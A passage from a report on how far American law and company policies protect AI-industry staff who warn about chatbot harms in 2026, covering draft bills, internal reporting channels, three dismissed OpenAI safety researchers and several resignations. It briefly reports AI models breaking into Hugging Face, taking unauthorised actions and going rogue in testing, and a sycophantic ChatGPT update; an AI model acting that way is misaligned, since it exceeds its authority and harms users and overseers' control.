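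Legislators could instead name the harms that concern them. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a "child safety incident" as the death or bodily injury of a minor that results from certain chatbot behaviour, so an injury to one child would meet the definition. Another bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), combines whistleblower protection with a duty to publish child protection plans. Protecting warnings about listed harms would be more predictable than a general danger standard, but a list could omit harms that legislators did not foresee, such as delusions, which few would have thought to include in 2023.

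### What Congress had done by December 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In July Senate Democrats blocked the bill from advancing because they objected to the government's handling of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported.

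On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which it said was based on the version the committee had approved on 16 June and the one the House of Representatives had passed on 22 July. The full Senate therefore appears not to have passed its own version, where the amendment would normally have been added. Negotiators could have added it instead, but the committee's short announcement does not show whether they did. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, so it gave staff no federal protection either way.

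On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act, to gather comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft also contains whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

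The draft would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53's whistleblower section would be vulnerable under that wording because it applies only to companies that develop very large models. Sections 1102.5 and 740 would be much safer because they cover employers outside the AI industry too. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

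In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the plan as the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers of the most advanced models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists audits, incident reports and emergency powers, but no section on whistleblowers. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new federal official (U.S. Congress, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Employees could presumably use that channel too, but confidentiality would not protect them from dismissal if their employer worked out who had filed the report.

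Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in late August one of the bill's sponsors was still pressing for a committee to consider it in September. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets. The bill would spare general laws and laws that protect minors, so section 1102.5 should survive, and SB 243 probably would as far as it protects children. SB 53's ban on retaliation might also survive, because it is not a rule about transparency, audits or incidents. But that ban protects two kinds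 of report, warnings of catastrophe and reports that a company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, staff could be left with only the protection for warnings of catastrophe, which does not cover the harms that worried ChatGPT's testers and advisers.

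## 2026: Internal reporting channels, dismissals and resignations

No American whistleblower law clearly protects employees who warn about flattery or dependence, so they must rely mainly on the channels their company provides. By January 2026 OpenAI had the most detailed published reporting policy of any leading AI company. Around the start of October the company fired three safety researchers, who said it was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outsiders.

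### How a concern is supposed to travel at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 separates "AI Safety Concerns" from misconduct such as fraud, harassment or leaks to the press (OpenAI, 2026). It defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include a gap in the launch process but not dependence or delusions, though the definition is broad enough to cover both. A tester who found an update sycophantic could report it without citing a law or predicting a catastrophe.

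OpenAI recommends that staff first discuss concerns with colleagues and managers. If that fails or feels unsafe, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance question people who report anonymously without learning who they are. OpenAI opened the line in April 2024, a year before the sycophantic update, but nobody has reported that the testers used it.

Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", so directors see a warning only if someone below them decides they should. Compliance can also conclude that the right people have enough information and have already made the decision or are making it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

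That procedure could have helped with the April 2025 update only if Compliance had looked beyond the launch team. The people who approved the update knew that the testers were uneasy, so Compliance might have closed the case, reasoning that the proper managers had decided. A more curious reviewer might have asked whether the approvers had seen the research on dependence or the strange emails to Sam Altman.

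The reporting channel would also have had to work fast, and OpenAI sets no deadline for handling safety concerns. For misconduct reports, it aims to send an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and it may check for retaliation after closing some kinds of case. For anonymous safety concerns, it promises only to give notice once the review has ended, which could be after the launch.

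How useful it is to start with managers also depends on who the managers are. When OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, The Next Web reported. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. In the case of sycophancy, safety staff might have prevented the problem if they had been present when engineers weighted the reward signals, but reporting to someone outside research would have helped more at the final launch meeting.

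AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy fully or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and little detail on how independent Compliance is of executives and company lawyers. The policy also omits the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

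The ban on retaliation covers anyone who provides services to OpenAI, which might include the clinical advisers whom most American laws leave out. But a company's promise is weaker than a statute. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out, when discussing the earlier policy, that most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. AIWI warns that at-will terms usually override a promise in a policy unless the company has made that promise binding.

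### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta offer

Outsiders know less about the other companies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages potentially catastrophic risks. The details in the table come from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) and from a page that Anthropic updated in July 2026. Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing arrangements in a questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

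| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymous reports | The board's role | Harms such as dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers or Compliance | Yes | A committee may see serious concerns | Not named, but the definition covers harm to customers |
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, for breaches of the scaling policy | Not described in the company's summary | Outside the published policy; staff can use a general forum for concerns |
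| Google DeepMind | Compliance, lawyers, human resources, an ethics officer or an outside party | Yes | Staff can report to a director or board committee | Not named, but the company says it covers "credible safety concerns" |
| Meta | Not published in full | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's published policy would be of little use to an employee worried that its chatbot, Claude, was making people dependent on it. The anonymous channel is for breaches of the scaling policy, so the employee would probably have to use the general forum. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its rules also cover credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy, but it has not published those rules. In December, the officer who received reports was Jared Kaplan, a senior executive who would in effect be checking his own company's compliance.

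On paper, Google DeepMind makes the strongest promises. It told the institute that it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff can go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. It called its policy public because Google's code of conduct is public, but AIWI counts Google DeepMind among the companies that have published no policy or only fragments of one. AIWI's description is more useful to employees, because they cannot hold a company to a deadline that appears only in a questionnaire.

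OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. That independence may do little to help with safety concerns at OpenAI, because under the January policy they do not lead to a formal investigation. Unlike the other two, OpenAI did not tick the box for misleading statements to outsiders about its AI. That could matter to an employee who thinks the company is telling parents that ChatGPT is safer than its own tests suggest. Nine states are suing OpenAI over claims of that kind.

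### Whether staff know about the channels and trust them

*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with the initiative's founder, Karl Koch, describes a survey of insiders. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a forum appeal, draws on interviews to report that many staff do not know, understand or trust the whistleblowing systems. One insider said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures".

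Neither finding shows how many staff distrust the channels now, because both predate OpenAI's 2026 revision and people who talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be more worried than their colleagues. It is still very plausible that staff are unsure how serious a psychological harm is, because an engineer who can recognise a stolen password may need a psychiatrist to say whether a chatbot's enthusiasm is dangerous. AIWI has since designed a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and plans to publish a report.

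Employees also have some reason to be afraid. AIWI cites figures from the SEC. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021 the person had told the employer first, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, the risk of retaliation for those who told the employer first, relative to those who did not, would be:

(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) = 1.27 / 0.20, or about 6 times as high

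This is only a rough guide, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. Part of the explanation is that an employer cannot easily punish someone for a report it hasn't heard about. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, and AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious.

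That advice is sensible for someone who has found fraud, but harder to follow for someone who thinks next week's chatbot update is too flattering, because only the company can change it in time. A regulator might take months to answer and may have no power over a chatbot's tone.

AIWI counted 16 cases in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists, and six in which people at AI and large technology companies had done so by name. Some of the anonymous insiders may have tried an internal channel first, so the count alone does not measure distrust of those channels. But OpenAI classes leaks to the media as misconduct, so people who take that risk presumably expect little from the hotline.

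### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on making OpenAI's models safe or keeping them aligned with human intentions. They were concerned about loss of control over AI, not psychological harm. Two of them had helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for Redwood Research and METR, two outside groups that OpenAI had given access to its records. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. An open letter from staff at several companies had adopted the term in July.

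The fullest account of the dispute is NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three gave different versions of what the company had told them:

- Balesni said that in the exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
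- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, she wrote, and had not managed to get the IT department to remove her access.

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, which they posted online, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely.

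OpenAI said each of the three had more than once "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the problem went beyond their dealings with the outside evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also gave NPR a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. No lawsuit over the dismissals has become public since October.

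The researchers gave first-hand accounts under their own names, but people who have just lost their jobs have an obvious interest in how the loss is explained. OpenAI's statement is also on the record, but outsiders can't check it because it names no document, date or recipient. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations doesn't settle why the researchers lost their jobs either, because a company can share an employee's aims and still resent how the employee pursued them.

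OpenAI's reporting policy might not have protected conversations with METR. Staff can go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company, but METR is none of these. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, so the dispute is about whether he went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. That limit is unclear for anyone whose work involves outside researchers. OpenAI's staff had to cooperate with a team at MIT to study dependence on ChatGPT, and a colleague planning another study like it might now share less.

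### Why outsiders can rarely tell retaliation from discipline

OpenAI may have punished a real breach more strictly because the people involved were critics, as it may also have done when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to Zvi, Aschenbrenner had shared his document six months earlier, after removing the confidential details. A long gap between an offence and its punishment invites suspicion, but a company may also have discovered the offence late.

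Outsiders usually hear a detailed account from the employee and a short denial from the employer. Employers have legitimate reasons for saying little, since they owe departing staff some privacy and could be sued for defamation. In Ryan Beiermeister's case, publishing the evidence might also have exposed the colleague who complained. But a company with something to hide benefits from saying little too.

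Some records could settle much of the October dispute. A written notice stating the rule, the date and the information involved would at least let the three answer the charge. METR presumably kept Korbak's messages, so OpenAI would not hold the only copy. A request to the IT department to remove Wang's access would support her account, while a log showing that she opened the executive's messages after she stopped needing them would support the company's. The start date of OpenAI's investigation would show whether it began before the researchers had annoyed anyone.

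The most revealing evidence would be how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 employees had mishandled sensitive information in the past year, that ten of them were outspoken about safety, and that the company dismissed three people, all from those ten. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of that result would be:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 720 / 59,280, or about 1.2%

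Such a figure would be hard to explain away unless the three had done something worse than the others. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations offers such an explanation, and it could be checked against the company's disciplinary files.

An investigator from outside the company could read those files without publishing them. To be credible, the investigator would need to report to independent directors, interview METR as well as the managers, and release at least a summary of the findings. OpenAI's normal misconduct procedure is less independent. After a check for conflicts of interest, its own staff gather the facts and then agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". This is an ordinary way to handle expenses fraud, but it is poorly suited to complaints about management itself.

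### The resignations of Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson

Employees who resign avoid a dispute over why they left, though their claims about the company can still be wrong. Of the three best-known resignations of 2026, Zoë Hitzig's was the most closely related to psychological harm. Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February because the company was introducing advertising to ChatGPT, which she feared would create the means and the motive to manipulate users. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and a company that sells advertisements earns more if they keep talking. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

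Hitzig was warning about an incentive, not a harm she had measured. Her warning carries more weight because in 2025 OpenAI counted users' more frequent visits in favour of the update it later withdrew. A promise to keep advertisements out of the answers also does not address the possibility that the company will train its models to give answers that hold people's attention.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of work on methods of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He warned of human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were caught in a race to build the technology first.

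Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Only one current employee had signed the Right to Warn letter by name in 2024, so open criticism by current employees had become easier, at least at Anthropic and on this subject. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

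*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's resignation post, which grew further when the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown. No resignation over chatbots and mental health has drawn a comparable response.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that its staff were smart and well-meaning, but that it was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises his central argument that trial and error makes failures inevitable and that their stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. His example was AI that went rogue during testing, so he too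 was writing mainly about control of AI.

He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In a hypothetical example, suppose one launch in ten has a serious fault and a safety check misses 20% of faults. Then 2% of launches go wrong, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 launches is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A second equally good, independent check cuts the failure rate to 0.4% per launch and the chance of at least one failure in 50 launches to about 18%. A third such check cuts that chance to about 4%.

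This works only if the checks are independent. Another test like OpenAI's offline evaluations or A/B test would also have missed the sycophancy in the April 2025 update, but testers who tried the model themselves did notice something.

His argument therefore applies fairly well to psychological harm, although he did not apply it that way himself. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve a product when mistakes are visible and reversible, such as a clumsy joke, but it works badly when harmed users give the chatbot a thumbs-up or die before they can complain. The comparison with nuclear power has limits because reactor designers know far better which accidents they are trying to prevent. Slow releases also delay improvements, such as GPT-5's better handling of delusions.

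According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI addressed the example of rogue AI but did not dispute that it relies on trial and error.

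### When objections changed a decision

Staff pressure has sometimes worked. After more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter calling for tools to slow AI development, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan reports that the letter was part of the reason. The effect was limited, because OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The signatories had to organise publicly and across several companies, so the episode is better evidence that employees can influence companies by acting in large numbers than that internal channels work.

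When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody had to win an argument with a manager, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

The clearest success on mental health was the break reminder, which OpenAI adopted months after its safety researchers suggested it. Objections from staff and advisers probably also contributed to the hold on adult mode. No one has reported that the formal channel played a part in either case.

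Successful channels may be more common than these examples suggest, because a problem that is reported and fixed internally rarely leads to a resignation, a lawsuit or a news story. Companies could correct that bias by publishing figures, as AIWI has asked them to do, on how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who reported concerns were satisfied. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have outsiders review it, but has not committed to publishing the results regularly. For chatbots, the most useful addition would be the number of concerns about users' mental health that the company received before a launch, and how many of those concerns changed the launch.
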